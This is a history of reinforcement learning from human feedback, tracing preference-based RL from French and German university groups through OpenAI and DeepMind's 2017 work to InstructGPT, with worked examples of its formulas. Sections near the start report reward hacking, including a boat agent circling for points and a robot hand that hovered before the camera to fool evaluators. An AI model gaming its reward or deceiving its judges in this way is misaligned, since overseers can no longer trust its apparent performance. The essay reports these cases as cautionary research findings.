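# From preference-based reinforcement learning to InstructGPT: what the labs owed to universities

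## Learning a goal from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of which of two outputs is better. It became famous through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, and other AI companies have since adopted it for their own language models. University groups in Europe and North America had been training software and simulated robots on preferences since about 2011, mostly under the name preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL). In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and at DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, made a method of this kind work with large neural networks. OpenAI then applied it to language models, and in 2022 published InstructGPT, the immediate forerunner of ChatGPT. People disagree about how much the companies took from the universities.

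### Agent, policy, reward, trajectory

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. In one task from the 2017 work, a simulated one-legged robot called the Hopper has to learn to do a backflip. The agent is the program that controls the robot. At every step it receives an observation (how high the body is, how the joints are bent, how fast everything is moving) and sends back an action, three numbers that drive three joints. The policy is the rule that determines the action from the observation, and is now usually a neural network. After each action the agent also receives a reward, a single number, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to find out by trying which actions lead to more reward. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions from start to end, and a segment is a short piece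 of one.

In reinforcement learning, somebody has to supply the reward. A video game's score will often do, but a backflip has no score. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the research, gives a reward formula that its staff wrote by hand for the backflip. The formula multiplies the speed of the backward roll by a factor that grows with the robot's height (weight 0.3), the product of motor commands and joint speeds (0.1), and backward sliding (0.05). It took two hours to write. The robot learned to flip, but OpenAI thought the result was a lot less elegant than the flip it got from human judgments.

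Hand-written rewards can fail even more badly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives players points for hitting targets but not for finishing the course. The staff had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without needing to finish the race. The learning algorithm had worked as intended, since it maximised the score it received. Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking, or specification gaming.

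One response is to write a more careful reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) shows why that is hard. A robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block upside down. To close that loophole, a designer has to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block, and it is easy to forget one of these. Krakovna and colleagues also argue that the problem grows as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm will find loopholes that a weak one misses.

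Designing a reward has other difficulties besides loopholes. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that a reward usually has to guide the agent towards the goal as well as define it, and that the two are hard to balance. A task with several aims needs a way to weigh them against each other, and the right weights may be unknown. Some outcomes also have no sensible numerical value. In a cancer-treatment problem, the patient's death ought to count as infinitely bad, but the standard algorithms can't handle infinite rewards, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary large penalty.

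### Why compare two behaviours

A person who could not write the backflip formula can still recognise a backflip, but could hardly demonstrate one by steering a one-legged robot by hand. This limits the use of methods that learn from demonstrations. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, who produced the backflip in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), therefore wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily perform it.

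Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare video clips rather than score them because, they write, they found it much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They give no measurement of this. In a related experiment, a program that knew the true reward stood in for the human and gave either comparisons or the exact total reward for each clip. On the simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that exact totals were hard to fit. On Atari video games, neither kind of answer was consistently better. Since no person took part, the experiment tested how easily a network learns from each kind of answer, but not how well people can give them.

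A ranking or a mark contains more information than a choice between two things, but Wirth and colleagues were also unsure whether people could convey the extra information reliably. In one experiment in their survey, Kupcsik and colleagues got better results from a mixture of marks and comparisons than from either alone. The argument for comparisons was therefore sensible, but in 2017 it rested on little evidence from people.

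The argument is easier to accept for language. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, sets two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side and asks which is better. Unlike "Who is the president of the United States?", this question has no right answer that a program could check, and a reader's preference is the closest anyone can get to a measurement.

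Methods also differ in what they ask a person to compare. Wirth and colleagues distinguish comparisons between two actions in the same situation, between two situations, and between two trajectories. Judging a single action requires foreseeing where it will lead, whereas a trajectory shows the result. Trajectories are therefore the easiest to judge, and most PbRL methods use them. But the algorithm then learns only that one attempt at a flip looked better than another, and must work out which moments made the difference. This is known as the temporal credit assignment problem.

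Comparisons do not end reward hacking, because the agent can exploit the judge. In one OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping on video. OpenAI dealt with that case by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

### From comparisons to a score

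RL needs a number, and comparisons are not numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each item has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends on the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

Suppose clip A has a score of 1.5 and clip B a score of 0.5. Then exp(1.5) is 4.48 and exp(0.5) is 1.65, so the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or about 0.73. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 also give 0.73, and equal scores always give 0.5. The Elo rating system in chess predicts results from rating differences in the same way, and a gap of 1.0 here corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

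Training uses the formula to find scores that make people's recorded judgments as probable as possible. The algorithm measures its error with the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. If the model gave A a probability of 0.73 and the person picks A, the loss is −ln(0.73), or 0.31. If the person picks B, which had a probability of 0.27, the loss is 1.31. A model that always gave both answers equal probability would have a loss of 0.69 every time. The algorithm also makes a larger correction after a less probable answer. It widens the gap between the scores of A and B in proportion to 0.27 if the person picks A, and narrows it in proportion to 0.73 if the person picks B.

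An agent keeps producing new behaviour, so scores for a fixed list of clips would be of little use to it. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to score every step, and added up the step scores to get a clip's score. Over many comparisons, steps that tend to occur in the winning clips get higher scores, which is how this approach handles credit assignment. Such a network is a reward model, which older papers call a utility function and Christiano and colleagues call a reward predictor. The formula is the same for language models, where A and B are two answers to one prompt.

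In the formula, the predicted chance of a "wrong" answer approaches zero as the gap between two scores grows, but a tired or careless person keeps making mistakes at some steady rate. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random. In the example, this lowers the prediction from 0.73 to 0.71, and no prediction can rise above 0.95.

The model also assumes that preferences follow a single order. If A beats B and B beats C, each with a gap of 1.0, the model predicts that A will beat C 88 percent of the time, even if nobody ever compared the two. Being able to make such predictions is a large part of its usefulness. However, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, notes that real preferences can be circular when the options are complicated. Someone might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of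 single scores can reproduce. A reader may also like one answer for its accuracy and the other for its tone, and the model has to reduce both qualities to one number.

### Three routes from preferences to a policy

A reward model is one of the things an algorithm can learn from comparisons. Wirth and colleagues sort the methods they survey by what the algorithm learns.

A learner can use comparisons to learn the policy directly. Wilson and colleagues did this in 2012 by keeping a probability for every policy in a family. Their algorithm draws two policies, runs both, and shows an expert the two trajectories. It then raises the probability of policies whose own behaviour resembles the preferred trajectory. This requires a measure of how similar two trajectories are, which is hard to define in many tasks. Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2013 and 2014) avoided the measure by comparing policies in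 pairs and ranking them by their wins. Their approach needed many judgments, because a judgment on one pair of policies cannot be reused for the next pair.

An algorithm can learn which of two options is better without giving either a score. In the 2012 method of Fürnkranz and colleagues, the algorithm tries each available action in a sample of situations and collects preferences between the actions based on what followed. It then trains a separate classifier for every pair of actions, so four actions require six classifiers. In a new situation, each classifier votes for one action of its pair, and the policy takes the action with the most votes.

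The learner can instead learn a score and then optimise it. The Bradley–Terry model is one way to fit the score, but several of the early groups used a ranking SVM, which requires the better item to win by a margin. Any ordinary RL algorithm can then maximise the score, using it to judge new behaviour without going back to the person. This greatly reduces the human time needed. The Hopper learned its backflip from about 900 comparisons of clips one to two seconds long, which took one person less than an hour, while the policy went through some 70 hours of simulated experience. The weakness is that the score is an estimate, so a policy that maximises it will also exploit its errors.

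RLHF for language models learns a score from human feedback and uses it to train the policy. The policy is the language model, the situation is the prompt and the words written so far, the action is the next word, and the trajectory is the finished answer. InstructGPT's training had three stages, and the second produced the reward model, which gives the score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons for separating the score from the policy, including that engineers can train the reward model with standard supervised learning and test it by itself, and that the agent can learn from the large amount of its behaviour that no person has looked at. According to the survey, hardly anyone trained policies directly on human feedback for a long time, until work on language models revived the approach.

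### Main events

- 2011: Akrour and colleagues in France and Cheng and colleagues in Germany independently introduce preference-based reinforcement learning.
- 2012: Akrour's group, and Wilson's group in the United States, publish algorithms that choose which comparison to ask for next.
- 2017: OpenAI and DeepMind researchers train deep neural networks on human comparisons, in Atari games and simulated robotics.
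- 2019: OpenAI applies the method to a language model.
- 2020: OpenAI uses it to train language models that summarise text.
- 2022: OpenAI publishes InstructGPT and, at the end of the year, releases ChatGPT.
- 2023: Stanford researchers publish direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

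## Three accounts of where the method came from

Histories of RLHF start in different years. Some researchers begin in 2011, with the two papers that introduced preference-based reinforcement learning. Popular histories often begin in 2017, with the paper from OpenAI and DeepMind. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) goes back to a French logic textbook of 1662. Starting in 2011 makes RLHF look like a university method that companies adopted, while starting in 2017 makes it look like a company invention.

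### One method under two names

In a survey written at LMU Munich and Duke Kunshan University, Kaufmann and colleagues trace RLHF "in its modern guise" to the 2011 papers by Akrour's and Cheng's groups. The name RLHF appeared about ten years later, in company papers from 2021 and 2022, including the InstructGPT paper. Kaufmann and colleagues write that it originally meant the same thing as preference-based reinforcement learning, the older name for learning behaviour from relative feedback.

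Their survey leaves most work from before 2017 to the PbRL survey by Wirth and colleagues, which they call the last comparable one. They also point out that researchers now cite the paper by Christiano and colleagues as a founding work of RLHF, although it used the term PbRL. That description of its terminology is slightly imprecise, since the paper uses "reinforcement learning from preferences" and similar phrases when describing earlier work. More importantly, Christiano and colleagues concede that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as those of Akrour's group in 2012 and 2014.

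Hüllermeier, one of the survey's four authors, co-wrote the 2012 paper that gave PbRL its formal framework with Fürnkranz, Cheng and Park. He knows the early work well, and he also gains if readers see RLHF as its continuation. But other university researchers make the same connection. Gopalan (2024) lists "PbRL as RLHF" among the topics of a university tutorial on preference learning.

Kaufmann and colleagues think PbRL and RLHF now mean different things. They use PbRL for learning from comparisons and rankings of trajectories, states or actions, and RLHF for a broader category that also includes scores, corrections, advice on what to do, implicit feedback and comments in ordinary language. They add that usage is confused and that this boundary is their own interpretation. Some researchers keep "PbRL" for methods that adjust the policy directly and "RLHF" for those that train a reward model,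 while others count reward models as part of PbRL. The narrower meaning, limited to comparisons and rankings, still fits language models well, since almost everyone in practice trains on pairwise rankings, as Lambert notes in the RLHF Book lecture on preferences.

The 2011 starting date also depends on how RLHF is defined. Researchers had trained agents on rewards given directly by people since at least 2001. Kaufmann and colleagues mention this work but set it aside because they are interested in methods that infer the goal less directly. Counting all training on human signals as RLHF would move the start back ten years, to a different set of universities.

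### A small technique made to work at scale

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues acknowledged "a large literature" on learning from preferences and claimed to have given the first evidence that its techniques could be "economically scaled up" to the most advanced RL systems of the time.

Christiano and colleagues backed the word "economically" with figures. The separate reward model cut the amount of behaviour people had to judge roughly a thousandfold. They put the computing for one Atari run at about $25. The 5,000 or so human judgments took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They argued that, since the judgments now cost about as much as the computing, there was less and less to gain from reducing the number of judgments further.

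The DeepMind members of the team were more reserved in a blog post, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017). They reported that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, including Qbert and Breakout, and thought that several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task were still too many for real-world use. The 2017 evidence therefore showed that the approach could work with deep networks, but it came from games and simulated robots, and the results were uneven.

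The labs were also interested in safety. OpenAI opened its June 2017 post by calling the removal of hand-written goal functions a step towards safe AI, and described the research as representative of its safety team's work. It acknowledged that others had already explored learning from human feedback, linking to four outside pages, and said its own contribution was to scale the approach up to much more complicated tasks. Leike and colleagues said one advantage of the method was that a person could spot and correct unwanted behaviour while the agent was still learning.

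This interest in safety may explain why two well-funded companies took up a technique little known outside its field and later applied it to language. Lambert and colleagues, who favour a different history, date the language-model branch of RLHF to a 2018 paper in which Leike and others asked how learned reward models might help to align more capable systems with their users' wishes. But if a university group had already published the same procedure for another reason, the labs' motive would not make it new.

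OpenAI's 2020 post *Learning to summarize with human feedback* described its approach as following directly from the company's earlier research. People outside the company often go further. In October 2026 the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton introduced Christiano to journalists before a lecture series Hinton had co-founded. According to the Canadian news site BetaKit, Hinton said that RLHF had made the public rollout of today's chatbots possible and had given OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, called Christiano "one of the inventors" of RLHF. BetaKit's journalist wrote only that Christiano had played a key role in introducing it.

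Hinton and Wiblin were each introducing a speaker, which doesn't call for a careful history. Hinton's remark is also about what RLHF made possible, and he could be right about that even if every part of the method came from a university. The simplest claim of this kind comes from the teaching blog Outcome School, where *What is Deep RL from Human Preferences?* calls the 2017 work "The Paper That Started RLHF".

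A more defensible version appears in a copy of Wikipedia's article *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The editors accept that RLHF was not the first successful way to use human feedback in RL, but write that most earlier attempts were narrow and hard to generalise, or struggled when the feedback was sparse or inconsistent. They credit OpenAI with the algorithm in its present form, which they date to OpenAI's paper on continuing and summarising text, not to the Atari and robot experiments.

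Some histories concentrate on the labs without claiming that the labs came first. In *A Tiny History of RLHF*, a chapter in the Manning edition of his book, Lambert says that he deliberately concentrates on recent work that led to ChatGPT, and he refers readers to surveys for the rest. *Introduction, History & Training Overview*, a set of reading notes on the book, describes the book's timeline as beginning with TAMER, a 2008 system in which people scored an agent's actions, with the 2017 paper as the primary reference.

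### Several fields meeting

Lambert gives a different answer when he writes about intellectual history instead of the path to ChatGPT. He, Gilbert and Zick call RLHF "the intellectual culmination of several distinct domains" and trace two main lines of that history.

One is the attempt to put a number on what people want. The authors of the 1662 *Port-Royal Logic* argued that a person deciding what to do must weigh how good or bad an outcome is by how probable it is. Bentham proposed in the early nineteenth century to measure everything in life on one scale, and Ramsey gave the idea its first quantitative form in 1931. Then in 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences meet four conditions, a single utility function can represent them, and the rational choice is the one with the highest expected utility. The conditions are:

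- completeness: the person can compare any two options;
- transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C;
- continuity: no outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else;
- independence: mixing the same third possibility into two options does not change which one the person prefers.

The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 supplied a way to estimate such scores from comparisons.

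The other line draws on control theory and psychology. Bellman showed in 1957 how to calculate the value of a situation from the immediate reward and the value of the situation that follows. His mathematics assumes a Markov decision process, an environment with fixed rules in which the next situation depends only on the current one and the action taken. The word "reward" came from experiments on animal learning. Researchers combined these ideas in the RL algorithms of the 1980s and 1990s, and deep networks later let them handle much larger problems.

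Lambert and colleagues are less concerned with credit than with what went wrong at the joins. Engineers took over RL's optimisation methods, but the guarantees behind those methods hold for a single, fixed reward function. A reward model is a noisy estimate that changes with the data. The theorem of 1947 fares no better, according to Lambert's lecture in the RLHF Book. Besides running in circles, preferences drift while people are labelling and depend on how someone frames the question, so that "essentially none" of the four conditions holds. (The infinitely bad death in the cancer-treatment problem violates continuity, too.)

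This account explains the assumptions inside RLHF persuasively. It explains the method's origins less well, because almost any RL method descends from Bellman and almost any method that scores preferences descends from utility theory. It does not show where the two lines met. Akrour's and Cheng's groups had already combined learning from preferences with RL in 2011, and Lambert and colleagues cite the survey of that work only briefly, beside the 2017 paper, as early RLHF. They also describe how inverse reinforcement learning, a neighbouring field, hardly took part. It infers a reward from observed behaviour, which is closely related to training a reward model, yet RLHF papers rarely mention it. Lambert and colleagues attribute this mainly to the engineering path people took to a stable method. That suggests that a few practical decisions shaped RLHF more than a general convergence did.

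Machine translation research provides better evidence that the method had more than one line of development. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) used people's judgments to train a translation system with RL. It came out of Heidelberg University in May 2018, more than a year before OpenAI published its first experiments with the method on language models. "Bandit feedback" is a judgment on the output the system produced, without a correct answer to compare it with. Kreutzer and colleagues collected five-point ratings and pairwise preferences, and studied how well a reward estimator could learn from them and how the quality of its estimates affected the RL that followed. The paper combined the main components of RLHF for text.

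In *Can Neural Machine Translation Be Improved With User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues used feedback from the online marketplace eBay and called their work "the first real-world application" of methods for improving neural translation with human reinforcement. They said earlier work had only simulated the feedback. Their claim to be first covers translation, not RL from human feedback in general.

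The Heidelberg University group did not present itself as the source of the labs' method. *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes the group's work from that of Christiano and colleagues on the grounds that others used human knowledge to speed up learning, whereas human feedback was the only reward available in Heidelberg's setting. This description does not fit the 2017 experiments, in which the agent never saw the true reward and the backflip task had none. A better contrast is that the Heidelberg researchers started with a system already trained on example translations and then adapted it with feedback, which is closer to InstructGPT than to a simulated robot that learns from scratch.

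The phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" also came from more than one place. By June 2021 Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) had used it in the title *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*. Riezler was at Heidelberg, and Kreutzer had by then moved to Google. Several groups could have arrived at such a plain description independently, so the name is weak evidence of who learned from whom.

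### Where the accounts part

Some of these views are compatible. Lambert and colleagues can be right about Bellman while Kaufmann and colleagues are right about Akrour. The accounts do disagree on four questions.

The early papers can show whether the algorithm existed before 2017. Kaufmann and colleagues would have a strong case if a university group had published the whole loop: fitting a score to comparisons, using RL to optimize that score, and then collecting new comparisons. Their case would be weaker if the loop ran only on tiny problems, relied on hand-coded features, or used a program in place of the human judge.

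Even a perfect match between a university's algorithm and a lab's would not show that the lab got the idea from the university. Akrour's and Cheng's groups arrived at preference-based reinforcement learning independently in the same year. A reference list shows which papers researchers knew when they wrote, but they sometimes find the closest earlier work only after building their own system. Stronger evidence includes acknowledgements, people who moved from a university group to a lab, and shared details too specific to be a coincidence.

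Everyone agrees that the labs scaled the method up, but they disagree about whether scaling counts as invention. If the university algorithms would have learned Atari games with enough computing power, the labs mainly contributed money and engineering. If the algorithms failed without further changes, the labs contributed ideas too. Experiments that remove the changes one at a time can help answer this, and Christiano and colleagues ran some. Commercial success doesn't help, since a method can transform an industry without being new. Experiments can't resolve the whole disagreement, because part of it is about what the word "invention" means.

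The last question is who has defined the subject since 2022. The evidence includes which papers researchers cite as the starting point, whose definitions and tests they use, and who has the data. Companies have the advantage in data. Lambert says in his lecture that a typical contract for human preference data costs about $500,000 and that the instructions for labellers normally never leave the lab. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT but later deleted them. Universities have more influence over definitions. Kaufmann and colleagues define RLHF broadly enough to include robots and games, and say that language models are not their main focus. Most newcomers meet RLHF as a stage in building a chatbot, and if researchers have come to use the term that way too, the labs have done more than universities to define the subject.

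## Was the algorithm already there? European preference-based reinforcement learning, 2010–2017

University researchers in Europe had published most of the RLHF loop by 2011 and all of it by 2016, including going back to the expert with questions about new behaviour. But they ran it on pendulums, grid worlds and small robots, and in most experiments a program answered the questions in place of a person.

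### The people

Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag worked at Orsay, near Paris, in TAO, a joint team of INRIA (the French national institute for computing research), the research agency CNRS and Université Paris-Sud. The other group spanned two German universities, with Johannes Fürnkranz and Sang-Hyeun Park at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Eyke Hüllermeier and Weiwei Cheng at Marburg. Both groups presented their methods in 2011, in the same volume of conference proceedings.

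The groups later mixed. By the time Wirth and colleagues published their PbRL survey in December 2017, Akrour had moved to Darmstadt, where Christian Wirth, Fürnkranz and the roboticist Jan Peters also worked. Gerhard Neumann, the survey's third author, had been at Darmstadt in 2016 but was by then at the University of Lincoln in England. Hüllermeier went on to Paderborn and then to LMU Munich, where he co-wrote the survey that traces RLHF back to 2011. Much of the funding was public, with the German Research Foundation and the European Union both supporting the Darmstadt work.

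### Ranking actions by simulation

The German method is further from RLHF than the French one, even though the longer paper on it has the title that became the field's name. Cheng et al. (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, introduced the method, and Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended it in 2012. They started from an existing technique, approximate policy iteration, which simulates every action in a sample of states and trains a classifier to pick the best one. Their version keeps the simulations and changes what the algorithm learns from them:

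1. Take a sample of states. In each state, simulate each available action and then follow the current policy for the rest of the episode. One such simulation is a roll-out. Repeat it many times, because chance affects the outcome.
2. Compare the actions in pairs. If the roll-outs that began with action a came out significantly better than those that began with action b, record that a beats b in this state.
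3. Train a label ranker on these records. A label ranker is a model that orders a fixed set of options according to the situation. Here it consists of one classifier for each pair of actions, and the classifiers vote.
4. Let the new policy take the top-ranked action in every state, and go back to step 1. In the experiments this ran for ten rounds at most.

The older technique discards a state unless one action is clearly better than all the others. Suppose a state offers four actions, two of them equally good and both clearly better than the other two. The older technique discards this state, whereas the preference version records four preferences from it.

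The first case study tested how much this matters. It used two tasks: keeping a pole upright on a cart for more than 1,000 steps, and rocking an underpowered car out of a valley in fewer than 75. Fürnkranz and colleagues made the tasks harder by dividing the same range of forces into 3, 5, 9 or 17 actions, so that neighbouring actions became nearly alike, and ran each learning problem 750 times with different settings. With nine actions, the preference version could use 78 percent of the sampled states on the pole task and 54 percent on the car task, compared with 27 and 15 percent for the older technique. As the number of actions grew, the preference version's success rate stayed about level while the older technique's fell. Comparing just two randomly chosen actions in each state also worked, but it took more simulated steps to reach the same success rate.

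All of these preferences came from numerical rewards. The second case study used no reward. It was based on a mathematical model of chemotherapy from Zhao and colleagues (2009), in which a higher dose shrinks the tumour but is more toxic to the patient. Zhao and colleagues had trained a policy on a reward with four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for a death. The German group replaced this reward with a rule for comparing two courses of treatment. If the patient survives one and dies under the other, the first is better. If the patient survives both, one is better only if neither its worst toxicity during the six months nor its final tumour size is higher than the other's. Otherwise the rule does not rank them.

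Fürnkranz and colleagues trained the program on 1,000 simulated patients, with four possible doses each month, and tested it on 200 new ones. Each of the four constant doses gave a different trade-off between toxicity and tumour size. No random mixture of constant doses beat the learned policy on both measures, although such a mixture did beat choosing doses at random. Fürnkranz and colleagues also report that the death rate was lower under the learned policy than under any of the others, by a statistically significant margin.

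So the method could learn without a reward, but nobody asked people for their preferences. It also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, which a real robot or patient does not allow.

The 2012 framework differs more deeply from RLHF in deliberately allowing pairs that cannot be compared, as in the cancer example. It therefore compares two policies by the whole range of outcomes each produces. One policy is better if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to reach that outcome or something preferable, a criterion called stochastic dominance. Fürnkranz and colleagues wanted to avoid numerical rewards, which they thought were often arbitrary. A reward model instead puts every answer on a single scale, which makes all pairs comparable. The labs chose a single scale, as did most of the European researchers who followed.

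The German group's motivating example did involve people. Chess books and databases annotate moves with symbols that run from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, and mark positions as better for White or for Black. The symbols rank moves and positions without giving them numerical values. Wirth and Fürnkranz later used annotated games to learn a scoring function for positions, which came close to a very good hand-made one, according to the survey by Wirth and colleagues. The best results took 2.12 million preferences, a large amount of human judgment for the period, and used only 15 features, which the researchers had chosen in advance. But the annotators had commented on other people's games, and the program never got feedback on its own play.

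### A score for a robot's behaviour

The French group worked on swarm robotics, the control of many small, unreliable robots that have to achieve something together. The goal is a property of the whole swarm, so nobody knows what reward to give a single robot. Nor can a person show a robot what to do by taking its place. Simulating a large swarm takes a lot of computation, and the results are inaccurate because cheap robots differ from one another. But an expert can still watch two behaviours and say which is closer to the goal.

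In 2011 Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, turned this into a loop. The robot demonstrates a policy, and the expert ranks it against the earlier ones. The algorithm fits a score to the rankings, and the robot uses that score to train by itself and find a new policy to demonstrate. They wanted the loop to work with a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings. They tested it on a robot that had to reach a target in a maze where different places looked alike to its infrared sensors, and on two robots that had to move in synchrony but could hardly tell each other from an obstacle. They also proved that the method converges on a small artificial problem.

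Scoring a behaviour requires a description of it. The parameters of the neural network that drives the robot describe its behaviour poorly, because a tiny change in them can reverse what the robot does at an obstacle. Akrour and colleagues instead used the robot's log of sensor and motor readings. An algorithm groups similar readings into clusters, and a behaviour is described by the fraction of time the robot spent in each cluster. Nobody designed these features by hand, although people often describe early PbRL as dependent on hand-coded features. However, the number of clusters grows exponentially with the complexity of the readings, so the approach would probably have been hopeless for a camera image or a game screen.

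The score itself is a weighted sum of these fractions. Akrour's group found the weights with a ranking SVM, which others had used to learn search rankings from clicks. For a pair in which the expert preferred behaviour 1 to behaviour 2, the loss is

L = max(0, 1 − θ·(ψ1 − ψ2))

where ψ1 and ψ2 are the descriptions of the two behaviours and θ is the list of weights. Take a robot with only two clusters, "moving freely" and "pressed against a wall". It spent 0.8 of its time moving freely in behaviour 1 and 0.5 in behaviour 2, so ψ1 = (0.8, 0.2), ψ2 = (0.5, 0.5), and the difference is (0.3, −0.3).

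- With weights (1, −1), the scores are 0.6 and 0. The better behaviour is ahead by 0.6, which is less than the required margin of 1, and the loss is 0.4.
- With weights (2, −2), the lead is 1.2 and the loss is zero.
- If the expert had preferred behaviour 2, weights of (1, −1) would put it behind by 0.6, and the loss would be 1.6.

Any weights that rank the pair correctly would reach the margin if scaled up enough, so the method also penalises large weights. The smallest weights that give this pair a margin of 1 are about (1.67, −1.67). When no weights satisfy every ranking, the method lets some pairs fall short of the margin and adds a penalty for the shortfall to the loss.

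The ranking SVM and the Bradley–Terry model both use the gap between two scores, but the ranking SVM stops pushing the scores apart once the gap is large enough. At a gap of 1.2, its loss is zero, while the log loss of the Bradley–Terry model is still 0.26, so training continues to widen the gap, though more and more weakly. The ranking SVM also gives no probability that the expert will prefer one behaviour, which makes it harder to reason about an expert who sometimes errs.

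The weights can also serve as rewards, since a positive weight on a cluster amounts to a small reward for every moment a behaviour spends there. Christiano and colleagues later trained a network to produce such a reward at every step. Instead of passing theirs to an ordinary RL algorithm, Akrour and colleagues searched for new policies with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to the policy's parameters, runs each variant and keeps the best. This method scores each variant as a whole, without tracking which moments contributed to the score.

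### Choosing the next question

The weighted sum gives zero weight to any cluster that no demonstrated behaviour has visited, so the score never encourages the robot to try anything new. In 2011 the group added a bonus for policies that differed from all earlier ones. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) replaced the bonus with a criterion for choosing which behaviour to show next. The paper also simplified the expert's task to saying whether the new demonstration was better than the best so far.

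The criterion, called expected utility of selection, came from research on online recommendation. It does not rely on a single set of weights, but considers all the weights that fit the expert's answers so far. For each candidate x, it asks how good the best behaviour will be once the expert has answered:

EUS(x) = P(x wins) × (expected score of x if it wins) + P(x loses) × (expected score of the current best if x loses)

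Suppose that two scoring functions, A and B, are equally likely to be right and that the current best behaviour scores 0.6 under both. A cautious candidate scores 0.65 under both, so the expert will certainly choose it and the robot will end up with a score of 0.65. A daring candidate scores 1.0 under A and 0.1 under B. Its average, 0.55, is below the current best. But if A is right, the expert will choose it and the robot will get a score of 1.0, and if B is right, the expert will reject it and the robot will keep the behaviour that scores 0.6. The expected score after asking is therefore 0.8, so the algorithm shows the daring candidate. The expert's choice also reveals which scoring function is right, whereas the expert would choose the cautious candidate under either one.

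Akrour and colleagues could not calculate the criterion exactly, because it is defined on behaviours and there is no practical way to work backwards from a behaviour to the parameters that would produce it. They used an approximation that scores the behaviour of policies the robot can run. On the car-in-the-valley task and the simulated cancer treatment, they report that a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy.

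In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag combined the same criterion with learning on the robot itself, and tested the approach in simulation and on the e-puck, a small wheeled robot.

### An expert who makes mistakes

By 2013 the French group was treating the expert as fallible. Sebag (2013) gave a talk on the subject, *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had the agent update a probability distribution over possible scoring functions after each of the expert's answers. Akrour's group developed the idea fully in *Programming by Feedback* (2014).

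The survey by Wirth and colleagues gives the formula. If the gap between two scores is larger than a threshold, ε, the expert always picks the better behaviour. If the gap is smaller, the chance of picking correctly falls linearly, from 100 percent at ε to 50 percent when the scores are equal. With a threshold of 1, a gap of 0.5 gives a 75 percent chance of a correct answer, and with a threshold of 2 it gives 62.5 percent. The threshold is unknown, so the algorithm combines the predictions for all thresholds up to some maximum.

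This covers an expert who can't tell similar behaviours apart, but not a careless one. Under this formula an expert never gets an obvious pair wrong, so a single mistake on such a pair would rule out every scoring function that rates the two behaviours far apart, perhaps including the right one. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that one answer in ten is random is cruder, but it allows for such mistakes.

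The 2014 method could improve its policy with either the evolution strategy or least-squares policy iteration, an RL algorithm that uses a store of recorded steps to estimate how much future reward each action will lead to. The second option brought the loop closer to RLHF, because the learned score served as the reward for an RL algorithm. But it needed a large store of steps recorded in advance, which Wirth and colleagues call unrealistic in many cases. The method also optimised its policy fully before each question, so early on it used a lot of computation optimising for a score that was still mostly wrong. The tasks included balancing a bicycle and a small grid world whose squares had deliberately similar true rewards. According to the survey, the best methods needed between 5 and 40 preferences on standard tasks of this sort.

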